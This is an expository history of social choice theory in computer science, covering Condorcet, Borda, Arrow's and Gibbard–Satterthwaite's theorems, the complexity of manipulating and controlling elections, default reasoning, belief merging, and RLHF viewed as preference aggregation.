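# How Social Choice Theory Entered Computer Science and AI Alignment

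## What voting theory offered computer science by the mid-1980s

Social choice theory is the study of methods for combining many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. The usual example is an election, but the same mathematics applies to a committee choosing a budget or a panel ranking job applicants. Two Frenchmen, the engineer Jean-Charles de Borda and the mathematician Marquis de Condorcet, argued about voting methods in the late eighteenth century. The American economist Kenneth Arrow developed a general mathematical theory of the subject in 1951. Computer scientists took it up in the late 1980s, first as a source of problems about computation and later as a way for software agents to reach joint decisions. Since 2023, some AI researchers have argued that developers who train models on many people's judgements should draw on the theory openly. Both groups drew on a fairly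 small set of ideas: a handful of voting rules, two impossibility theorems, and an old dispute about whether anyone can measure one person's satisfaction against another's.

### Profiles and rules

An alternative is anything the voters might choose, such as a candidate, a tax rate, or a sentence. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings of the alternatives. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners, or a ranking.

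| | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B |
| Second choice | B | C |
| Third choice | C | A |

Condorcet proposed comparing the alternatives two at a time. An alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. Suppose five voters rank A, B and C. If three of them put A first and the other two put it last, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner.

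Borda had proposed in 1770 to count positions instead. Under the Borda rule, each alternative gets one point for every alternative ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. A gets two points from each of three voters, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. C gets 2. So B wins, although a majority prefers A to B. Condorcet attacked Borda's rule in 1788 with an example of this type. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) give a simplified version of his example in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*.

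B's win under the Borda rule depends on C being on the ballot. B and C are clones, meaning alternatives so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. All five voters prefer B to C, so C cannot win, but its presence gives B five points and A only three. Without C, A wins 3 to 2. Whoever draws up the list of alternatives can therefore settle a Borda election by adding a weaker clone of a favourite. A defender of Borda can reply that two voters put A last while nobody puts B last, which a majority count does not reflect, but this reply looks weaker because B's lead depends on C.

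A would win here with different points. If a first place earns 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place some value *s* in between, A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3*s*, so A wins whenever *s* is below one third. But no value of *s* elects the Condorcet winner in every profile. Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, give an example by Peter Fishburn with 17 voters. The Condorcet winner beats its two rivals 9 to 8 and 10 to 7, and scores 6 + 7*s*. One of the rivals scores 8 + 6*s*, which is larger for every *s* from 0 to 1.

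Two other classical rules do elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by their head-to-head majority wins minus losses. In the five-voter profile, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2. The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny defined in 1959, returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. The ranking A, B, C agrees completely with three ballots and disagrees with each of the other two on A against B and A against C, for a total of 4 disagreements. The next-best ranking is B, A, C, with 5.

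A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose three voters hold these rankings:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic even though no individual voter's ranking is. Borda gives all three alternatives 3 points, Copeland gives all three a score of 0, and three rankings tie under Kemeny with 4 disagreements each. Any rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike has to return a tie here, because each alternative occupies each position exactly once.

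Condorcet also treated a ballot as evidence about a fact, rather than only as a statement of what the voter wants. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. These assumptions are demanding, and if voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

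### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's predecessors mostly took a particular rule and looked for faults in it. Arrow wrote down conditions that a rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists them in their modern form:

- The rule accepts every possible profile.
- Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
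- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. This is unanimity, or the Pareto condition.
- The collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter is a dictator, that is, someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that with two or more voters and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five.

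Independence is the condition that most often causes confusion, because it concerns changes in the ballots, not the removal of an alternative. In the five-voter profile, if the two voters who rank B over C over A move C to the bottom, their ballots become B over A over C, and no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. Yet the Borda totals become 8 for A and 7 for B, so the winner changes from B to A, which violates independence. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can produce a cycle, so it fails the second condition.

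The proof also uses the majority cycle. A group of voters is decisive if the collective ranking puts one alternative above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else reports. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split in two. Suppose the first part ranks A over B over C, the second part B over C over A, and everyone outside the group C over A over B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking must put B above C. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part on a pair where every other voter disagreed. If it does not, it must put B above A, which agrees with the second part against everyone else. Independence extends the result to every profile with the same split on that pair, and a further step, again using unanimity and independence, extends it to all pairs. One of the two smaller groups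 is therefore decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

The theorem shows that no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a coherent collective ranking while ranking each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair and without letting one person dictate the result. Every voting rule in use gives up at least one of these conditions, and the practical question is which one to give up. Brandt and colleagues state a version of the theorem for choosing a winner instead of a full ranking. The same contradiction arises there if choices from a short list must agree with choices from a longer list that contains it.

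### What a ranking leaves out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen took it to show that rankings carry too little information for good social decisions.

Sen's reading depends on the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. Ordinal information is only the order of a voter's preferences, such as A over B. Cardinal information also includes how strong those preferences are, usually as a number called a utility. In the five-voter profile, the three A voters might barely care whether A or B wins while the two B voters dread A, or it might be the other way round. The ballots are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only ballots must give the same result. Borda's points would also be the same, because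 they come from positions on the ballot, even though they look like measures of strength.

Arrow rejected the obvious remedy, which is to ask people for numerical utilities and add them up. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view he shared with economists such as Lionel Robbins. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they describe or the choices they predict, but it gives that person ten times as much weight in the sum. People's behaviour therefore can't determine a common unit. Sen answered that a planner comparing states of society, unlike an official counting votes, may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare and may even need them.

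In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best formal support for adding up individual utilities. He proved that if individual and social preferences over gambles all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and society follows the individuals whenever they are unanimous, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the problem of comparing different people's utilities remains.

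### Honest ballots

Arrow and Harsanyi both took preferences as given, but voters have to report theirs and may do better by misreporting them. Under the Borda rule, B beats A 7 to 6. If one of the three A voters pretends to prefer C to B and submits A over C over B, B drops to 6 points and ties with A. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, A then wins, so this voter gains by lying.

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts all rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and has at least three alternatives that could win. In a dictatorship, the winner is always the same voter's favorite among the alternatives that could win. Any non-dictatorial rule that meets these three conditions therefore sometimes lets a voter gain by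 casting a false ballot.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can only hurt you. The theorem may also not apply if voters' preferences have a known structure. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, selecting the median favourite is then strategyproof. A voter who wants a higher rate than the median changes nothing by exaggerating upwards, and reporting a rate below the median can only move the result further from the one they want. However, Brandt and colleagues point out that the designer of a rule generally cannot control whether voters' preferences have this shape.

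### Easy and hard computations

By the 1980s economists and mathematicians knew a good deal about which properties voting rules could have, but they had paid little attention to the work of computing a result. Theoretical computer scientists had a vocabulary for describing that work. They measure a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input. If that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, the method runs in polynomial time, and they count the problem it solves as tractable.

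The Borda and Copeland rules are easy to compute, since Borda needs only addition and Copeland needs only a count for each pair of alternatives. The direct method for Kemeny's rule is to try every ranking. Three alternatives have 6 possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have roughly 2.4 billion billion. A machine that tested a billion rankings per second would need 77 years to try all the rankings of twenty alternatives.

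A slow method does not prove that no fast one exists, so computer scientists compare problems with one another. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take very long. One example is whether a road map allows a round trip through every town exactly once, since a given route is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual instances may be quick to solve, which matters a great deal if somebody hopes to use the difficulty as a defence. In 1989 three researchers applied this test to both counting and manipulating votes, and social choice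 theory began to enter computer science.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The later part of the history concerns a method of training AI models called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and have it produce two or more outputs for the same request. Human annotators compare the outputs and mark which they prefer. The developers use the pooled comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score predicting human preference, usually using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that it produces outputs with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the terms of voting theory, the annotators are voters and the outputs are alternatives.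 Each annotator supplies a few ordinal comparisons and sees only a tiny share of the possible outputs, yet the reward model gives every output a single number. Where annotators disagree, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule because it determines how their conflicting preferences are combined.

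## 1987 to 1992: winning and manipulating elections as computing problems

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology in operations research, a field that uses mathematical models to make better decisions. In 1987 they began presenting results that treated a voting rule as an algorithm, a procedure that takes in ballots and outputs winners. Trick (2009), in *An Operations Research Look at Voting*, recalled that this idea was new at the time, though it looks obvious now. It let them ask how long a rule takes to run and how long a dishonest voter would need to work out a useful lie. They wanted rules that could determine the winners quickly but would make such a lie slow to find.

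### Elections that are hard to count

One of their examples came from Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, who proposed a voting rule in 1876. Dodgson's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become one. In the three-voter cycle of the previous section, A beats B but loses to C. If the voter who ranks C over A over B swaps the first two names, A beats both rivals 2 to 1, so A's Dodgson score is 1. B and C also score 1, so all three tie.

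Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won under Dodgson's rule. In Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi jokes that a winner's term could expire before anyone had established the victory.

Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard to compute. The three authors also put forward what they called an impracticality theorem. In Trick's statement of it, finding the winner is NP-hard under every rule that treats candidates alike, elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and is consistent. A rule is consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters agree on a result, the combined electorate reaches it too. The theorem does not cover Borda's rule, which can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, or Copeland's, which is not consistent. Giving up consistency therefore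 allows a rule that is quick to compute and elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, which makes this theorem easier to avoid than Arrow's.

*Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1999) later settled how hard it is to find the winner under Dodgson's rule. The problem is among the hardest that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit a batch of NP questions all at once and always get correct answers. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) reports the same classification for Kemeny's rule.

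These results don't affect elections with few candidates, since the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. For larger elections, Trick thought that shortcuts that usually give the right answer would be of little use in many applications. An electoral office has to name the right winner every time, even when the ballots make the winner hard to compute.

### A quick way to find a false ballot

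The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards a false ballot. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted this and asked how hard it is to find that ballot. They framed the problem as a yes-or-no question. Given the candidates, a favourite *c*, and the rankings of all the other voters, can the last voter submit a ranking that makes *c* a winner, either outright or in a tie? Real voters don't know all the other ballots, but Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick deliberately assumed that the manipulator does, because a problem that is hard with full information is no easier with less.

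Their first finding was discouraging. A simple procedure, which they named Greedy-Manipulation, finds a successful ballot under most familiar rules:

1. Put *c* at the top of the ballot.
2. Look for a remaining candidate who could take the next place down without stopping *c* from winning, and put that candidate there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point nobody fits, report that *c* cannot win.

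The procedure finds the false Borda ballot from the previous section, which one of the three A supporters used to turn B's 7 to 6 win into a tie. The other four ballots give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. The procedure puts A first, which raises A to 6. Putting B second would raise B to 7 and make B the winner, so the procedure puts C second, which raises C to only 3. B goes last and stays at 6, tied with A.

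Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists if the rule meets two conditions. The first, which they called responsiveness, is that the rule gives each candidate a score and the highest score wins. The second, monotonicity, is that changing a ballot cannot lower a candidate's score if everyone ranked below that candidate stays below.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure gets stuck although a successful ballot exists. Let *u* be the unplaced candidate whom the successful ballot ranks highest. If *u* took the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below it, and the successful ballot also ranks all of those below *u*. So *u* would score no more than it does with the successful ballot, and *c*, being on top, would score no less. Since *c* wins with the successful ballot, *c* would still be ahead of *u*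 or level with it. The procedure could therefore have placed *u*, so it was not stuck.

With twenty candidates, the procedure computes scores at most 400 times, far fewer than it would need to try every possible ballot. Plurality, where each voter names one candidate, meets both conditions, as do Borda, Copeland and maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Rules that combine these scores are open to the same procedure, such as one that adds one third of the Borda score, one fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score.

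False ballots can also hurt the people who cast them. In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) describe a hypothetical Borda election with 209 voters and three options. Honest ballots would give the two popular options 307 and 306 points, and the third option 14, since 202 voters rank it last. But if every supporter of a popular option ranks the other popular option last, the totals become 203, 208 and 216, and the third option wins.

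### A chess tie-break that defeats the procedure

Bartholdi and colleagues turned to second-order Copeland to find a rule that resists manipulation. The Copeland rule often produces ties. Second-order Copeland breaks them by adding up the Copeland scores of everyone a tied candidate has beaten, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The international and American chess federations used this tie-break, or minor variants of it, in tournaments.

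Greedy-Manipulation fails here because a candidate's tie-break score depends on more than which candidates the ballot ranks lower. Suppose a rival has beaten X, and the manipulator's ballot decides the contest between X and Y. Ranking X above Y raises X's Copeland score, which raises the rival's tie-break score wherever the ballot ranks the rival. The manipulator therefore cannot be sure of any candidate's final score until the ballot is complete.

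The failure of one procedure does not rule out another quick one, so Bartholdi and colleagues used a reduction. They showed how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into an election, so that anyone who could quickly find a successful ballot could quickly solve the original problem. They started from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "*x* or not-*y* or *z*", can each be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true item. In their version, each clause has three variables and each variable appears in four clauses. This version is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

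Their election has a candidate for each clause, one for each variable, one for each variable's negation, the favourite *c*, and many fillers. The other voters' ballots settle almost every head-to-head contest by two votes, too many for one voter to reverse. Only the contests between a variable and its negation are tied. The manipulator's ballot decides those, and the loser of each counts as true.

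Each clause candidate is tied with *c* on the Copeland score. Among the variables and negations, it has beaten only the three that appear in its clause. It starts the tie-break three points behind *c* and gains a point each time one of those three wins its remaining contest. If all three win, all three are false, and the clause candidate ties with *c* on the tie-break too. So *c* is the sole winner exactly when every clause has at least one true variable or negation, and finding a ballot that achieves this means solving the satisfiability problem.

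The fillers make these elections very large. A formula with 30 variables has 40 clauses and becomes an election with 1,302 candidates, yet a computer could still try all of the roughly one billion ways to decide the tied contests. The proof therefore doesn't show that a committee of ten is safe from manipulation, though smaller elections might be hard to manipulate for some other reason.

### Single transferable vote

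Few electorates use second-order Copeland, but in 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for a much more common rule, single transferable vote, in elections for one seat. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) lists several parliaments, the General Synod of the Church of England and the Academy Awards among the rule's users. In each round of counting, if no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next name on it.

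A manipulator may need to keep certain weak candidates in the race so that their votes don't pass to a rival, and each rescue can change who drops out next. Bartholdi and Orlin built elections in which choosing whom to rescue amounts to a standard NP-complete problem, choosing three-element sets from a collection so that together they cover each element of a larger set exactly once. In 2010 Faliszewski and Procaccia could name only one other natural rule, Ranked Pairs, that had been proved NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate.

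### Control by the organiser

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) studied how the chairman of an election can change its result even if everyone votes sincerely. Their chairman knows every voter's ranking and can add, remove or divide up the candidates or the voters. They compared plurality with what they called Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner and leaves the result undefined if there isn't one. A voting rule is immune to a form of control if the chairman can never use that control to turn his favourite from a loser into the sole winner. A rule that isn't immune is vulnerable if a polynomial-time method always finds a way to do this when one exists, and resistant if finding one is NP-hard.

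| Control by | Plurality | Condorcet voting |
|---|---|---|
| adding candidates | resistant | immune |
| removing candidates | resistant | vulnerable |
| dividing candidates into groups | resistant | vulnerable |
| adding voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| removing voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| dividing voters into groups | vulnerable | resistant |

Under plurality voting, each ballot counts for only one candidate, so a chairman who adds or removes voters just has to count supporters. But changing the list of candidates moves votes from one candidate to another, and the effect of each change depends on the other changes. Under Condorcet voting, the result between two candidates stays the same whoever else is running, so a chairman who may remove candidates only has to remove those who beat the favourite. But a single extra voter affects every head-to-head contest at once.

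The proof about adding candidates to a plurality election includes an example in which the chairman's favourite has 18 votes, the leader has 26, and a third candidate has 15. The chairman has five possible spoilers to choose from. Nine of the leader's voters each have three spoilers they would switch to. Every spoiler who enters also takes one vote from the favourite and one from the leader, but none from the third candidate. The favourite needs all nine voters to switch, and the chairman can add at most two spoilers, because three would bring the favourite down to 15 votes, level with the third candidate. Exactly one pair of spoilers attracts all nine, and the favourite then wins with 16 votes, against 15 each for the leader and the third candidate.

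A chairman with five possible spoilers has only 32 combinations to check, but with fifty there are more than a quadrillion. NP-hardness doesn't protect an election from a chairman who has one obvious spoiler available, because the chairman only has to compare the election with and without that candidate.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

Bartholdi and colleagues raised the objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so elections that are hard to manipulate might be rare. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it proves that some elections are manipulable without showing how many. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that NP-hardness protects elections well. One manipulable election is enough to prove that a rule is not strategyproof, whereas computational hardness is a poor defence if it fails in most elections. They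 compared their aim to that of cryptography and said they would have preferred a guarantee that cheating is dependably hard, which they thought was beyond the complexity theory of the day. They also conceded that real preferences might have a structure that makes cheating easy, and that good shortcuts might exist.

Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang later pointed out that most human elections have few candidates. With four candidates there are only 24 possible ballots, and a voter can try them all under any rule that is quick to count. They found that manipulation becomes hard again when several manipulators work together and votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, because it then matters which manipulator casts which ballot. For most of the rules they studied, working out how the manipulators should vote is NP-complete with only three or four candidates.

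Even so, NP-complete problems about weights can be easy in practice. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete but can be solved quickly when the numbers are reasonably small.

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm argued more broadly that no reasonable rule is hard to manipulate in most elections. They showed that a coalition can easily work out how to vote if the rule is weakly monotone, which is a very natural condition, and the coalition can make either of exactly two candidates win. In their simulations the second condition held with high probability, but they tried only particular distributions of votes and small numbers of candidates.

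The size of the coalition also matters. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied rules such as Borda that give candidates points for their positions on each ballot. Under fairly general assumptions about how votes are distributed, they found a threshold for coalition size near the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 honest voters, a coalition much smaller than 100 can almost never change the result, and one much larger than 100 can almost always change it with a crude strategy. The difficulty of computing a manipulation could matter only in the narrow range between those sizes.

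In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about how often manipulation succeeds. They assumed three candidates, a voting rule that treats the candidates alike, and voters who each pick a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. As Walsh states the result, if the rule is far from any dictatorship, there is a voter for whom a random false ballot succeeds with probability at least a constant divided by the number of voters. With a million voters that chance may be tiny, but it shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of voters, which is far too slow for anything like cryptographic security.

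With three candidates, however, a manipulator has only six ballots to try, so the theorem is mainly about how often opportunities for manipulation arise. It became a serious argument against the idea that computational difficulty protects elections in 2010, when Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended it to any number of candidates. Faliszewski and Procaccia thought this settled the question for random votes but left it open for real ones, which are far from random.

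Structure in the votes often removes the computational protection against manipulation. Under the veto rule, each voter strikes out one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest strikes wins. Manipulation by a weighted coalition is NP-hard under this rule with three or more candidates, but Walsh reports that it becomes easy if preferences are single-peaked. Under single transferable vote, manipulation by a weighted coalition stays NP-hard even with single-peaked preferences.

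Walsh also ran experiments on one manipulator under single transferable vote and on weighted coalitions under the veto rule, using random votes, correlated votes and votes from real elections. In many of these elections, a computer could quickly find a manipulation or prove that there was none. Under single transferable vote, a simple recursive algorithm did so in reasonable time even with hundreds of candidates. Under the veto rule, he found hard cases when the votes were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced, but adding a single voter whose vote was uncorrelated with the rest made them easy.

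The Borda rule shows that a hardness proof may mean little in practice. In 2011 researchers proved that working out how two Borda manipulators should vote together is NP-hard, settling one of the last open problems of this kind. But Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had already found a simple greedy method that needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum, so a coalition with one member to spare can succeed without solving the hard problem.

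Some researchers have tried to design voting rules that are harder to manipulate. If the organiser first pairs off the candidates and only the winner of each pair advances to a plurality vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard. It becomes harder still if the organiser draws the pairs after voters submit their ballots. These are also worst-case results, so the same objection applies.

Trick himself came to think that shortcuts probably are useful to manipulators. He pointed out that manipulation requires an opportunity and someone who recognises it, and computational difficulty affects only the chance of recognising it. Not knowing how others will vote is probably a larger obstacle for human voters, but the hardness proofs deliberately assume that the manipulator knows this. Software agents are a greater worry because, as Faliszewski and Procaccia note, they can spend the time and computing power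 needed to analyse an election in detail and have no sense of moral obligation to vote honestly. Nobody had shown that a natural rule would stop such agents in most elections, so NP-hardness alone was a weak reason for a designer to choose a rule.

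## 1988 onward: Arrow's theorem in default reasoning and belief merging

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied elections with ordinary voters and candidates. At about the same time, artificial intelligence researchers began to apply Arrow's theorem to the problem of how a single program should choose between conflicting conclusions, which involves no voters.

### Reasoning by default

A default is a rule whose conclusion holds unless something contradicts it. If Bill is an accountant, a program might assume that he is mild-mannered and drop the assumption if it gets contrary information. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Programs need defaults because they can't check everything, and a quick guess that is usually right is often better than a long search.

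Defaults can conflict. *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (Doyle, 1988) gives the example of Bill, who is both an accountant and a member of the Hell's Angels motorcycle club. Accountants are mild-mannered by default, while members of the Hell's Angels are rough-mannered by default.

By 1988 there were several formal theories of default reasoning, and they handled such conflicts differently. Sceptical theories draw no conclusion about Bill's manners, while credulous theories allow either conclusion, which gives two possible sets of beliefs. Doyle thought that neither policy was right in every case. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of several diseases, and the treatment for each is dangerous to someone with one of the others. The doctor should withhold treatment if the patient will probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, but should guess the disease and treat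 it if the patient is likely to die otherwise.

Doyle wanted to know whether one universal theory could settle all conflicts between default rules. He treated each default as a voter that ranks the program's possible states of belief, which made combining defaults a problem of group choice. In these terms, a sceptical theory follows only unanimous preferences, and a program that applies one rule and ignores the rest has a dictator. Doyle claimed only that Arrow's theorem raised doubts about a universal theory, because the theorem's conditions may suit groups of people but not default rules. For example, people would object to settling a disagreement by killing or exiling the dissenters, but programs routinely delete beliefs to restore consistency.

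### An impossibility theorem for defaults

Doyle and Michael Wellman turned these doubts into a theorem in 1989 and published a fuller version, *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, in 1991. The voters in the paper are criteria for choosing between states of belief. A criterion can be a single default rule or a general principle, and general principles conflict too. For example, one principle for predicting whether a baseball team will win today is to look only at past games played under the same conditions, and another is to use a large sample. These conflict when few past games match today's conditions.

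Unlike Arrow's voters, a criterion may leave some pairs of states uncompared, so Doyle and Wellman added a condition that Arrow did not have to state separately.

| Arrow's condition for voters | Condition for criteria |
|---|---|
| The rule accepts every profile and returns a ranking | The method accepts any criteria, including incomplete ones, and returns an ordering without cycles |
| Unanimity | If some criterion ranks one state above another and none ranks them the other way, the overall ordering does too |
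| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The same, for states of belief |
| No dictator | No criterion always gets its way |
| Implicit, since a ranking covers every pair | If any criterion compares two states, the overall ordering does too, though it may rank them level |

If every criterion ranks all the states, the first four conditions give Arrow's theorem again. But default rules might produce only special kinds of ranking, just as voters choosing a tax rate may have single-peaked preferences. The main step of the argument rules this out. Consider a rule of the form "conclude R unless something contradicts R". Doyle and Wellman interpret it as ranking states that include a belief in R highest, states that include a belief in not-R next, and states with no view on R lowest. They took six such rules about six unrelated statements and constructed three states of belief, here called X,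 Y and Z:

| Statement | X | Y | Z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | no view | false | true | Z, Y, X |
| R2 | no view | true | false | Y, Z, X |
| R3 | true | no view | false | X, Z, Y |
| R4 | false | no view | true | Z, X, Y |
| R5 | true | false | no view | X, Y, Z |
| R6 | false | true | no view | Y, X, Z |

The six rules produce all six possible rankings of X, Y and Z. If the known facts exclude every other state, default rules can disagree about these three in every way that voters can, so Arrow's theorem applies. Extending the result to incomplete criteria takes little more work, because the added condition guarantees that the overall ordering compares any two states that some individual ordering compares, and Arrow's proof needs no other comparisons.

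Priority lists are the only methods that meet all the conditions except the ban on dictators. The top criterion decides every comparison except those it ranks as ties, the second decides those that remain, and so on. Some default theories already worked roughly this way. Doyle and Wellman thought priority lists too rigid, because the top criterion prevails even when all the others give the opposite ranking, and designers have to place every new criterion in the list.

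Giving each criterion authority over its own subject doesn't solve the problem either, as Sen showed for people in 1970. Suppose one criterion has authority over A and B and ranks A higher, and another has authority over C and D and ranks C higher. If every criterion also ranks B above C and D above A, the overall ordering must put A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A, which is a cycle.

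Doyle and Wellman considered several ways around the impossibility result. Each criterion could report how strongly it favours one state over another, on a scale shared by all criteria, and the program could add up the numbers. Arrow had rejected this remedy for people. It needs both the strengths and the shared scale, because strengths that can't be compared between criteria don't help, and comparisons between criteria without strengths lead to methods that are almost dictatorial. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers would want to assign a number to every state of belief. Asking only for the best states instead of a full ordering doesn't help much, because the impossibility proofs still apply.

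Giving up independence may be easier to accept. Many working programs already violated it, since they compared only the alternatives they had explicitly represented. A program could also draw no conclusion in the hardest conflicts, or follow a priority list that is sometimes wrong. To choose between these compromises, a designer has to know how often each kind of conflict arises and how serious the resulting errors are.

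Arrow's mathematics applied to default reasoning almost unchanged, but the ban on dictators needed a new justification, because there is no duty to treat default rules fairly. Doyle and Wellman argued on practical grounds that every known criterion covered only some of the relevant considerations, and that designers should be able to add criteria without rebuilding the system. They accepted that the theorem would be irrelevant if someone found one criterion good enough to decide everything.

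### Revising beliefs

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, extended the result to belief revision, the problem of what to give up when new information contradicts old beliefs. A leading theory, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, relied on a complete ranking of statements by how firmly the reasoner should hold them. Doyle objected that nobody has such a ranking in practice. People keep one belief over another because it is more specific, more recent, more probable or from a better authority, and these reasons can conflict. The same impossibility result applies to combining them into a single ranking.

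A fixed ranking can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a reasoner has to give up either one belief or a thousand others of almost equal value. Under a method Bernhard Nebel had proposed, if the single belief ranks slightly above each of the others, the reasoner keeps it and discards the thousand. Majority voting could let the thousand beliefs together outweigh the one, but a ranking of individual beliefs cannot express it. Doyle suggested that the impossibility might disappear if all criteria had some special form, such as always favouring more information, but he left the question open.

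### Merging databases

Belief merging combines several databases that contradict one another when none has priority, whereas belief revision gives priority to the new information. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example with three databases. The first contains *a* and "if *b* then *c*", the second contains *a* and *b*, and the third contains not-*a*. Only *a* is in dispute, so the merged database can keep *b* and "if *b* then *c*". Together these imply *c*, which no single database implied.

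Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, describe a framework in which a merging method takes a profile of databases and a constraint that the result must satisfy. A possible world makes each basic statement either true or false, and a database allows the worlds in which everything it contains is true. Their nine conditions amount to the following:

- The result satisfies the constraint, and is consistent if the constraint is.
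- If the databases and the constraint are consistent together, the result is simply their combined content.
- Only the logical content of the databases and the constraint matters, not the wording.
- When two databases both satisfy the constraint, the method favours neither.
- If the results for two separate groups have worlds in common, the result for the combined group is exactly those worlds.
- If the constraint becomes stricter and part of the old result still satisfies it, that part is the new result.

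The condition about two groups resembles the consistency condition in Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's impracticality theorem. The condition about stricter constraints resembles the one about short and long lists in the version of Arrow's theorem for choosing a winner. Even so, some methods meet all nine conditions. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that these are exactly the methods that assign each profile a suitable ranking of possible worlds and return the best worlds the constraint allows.

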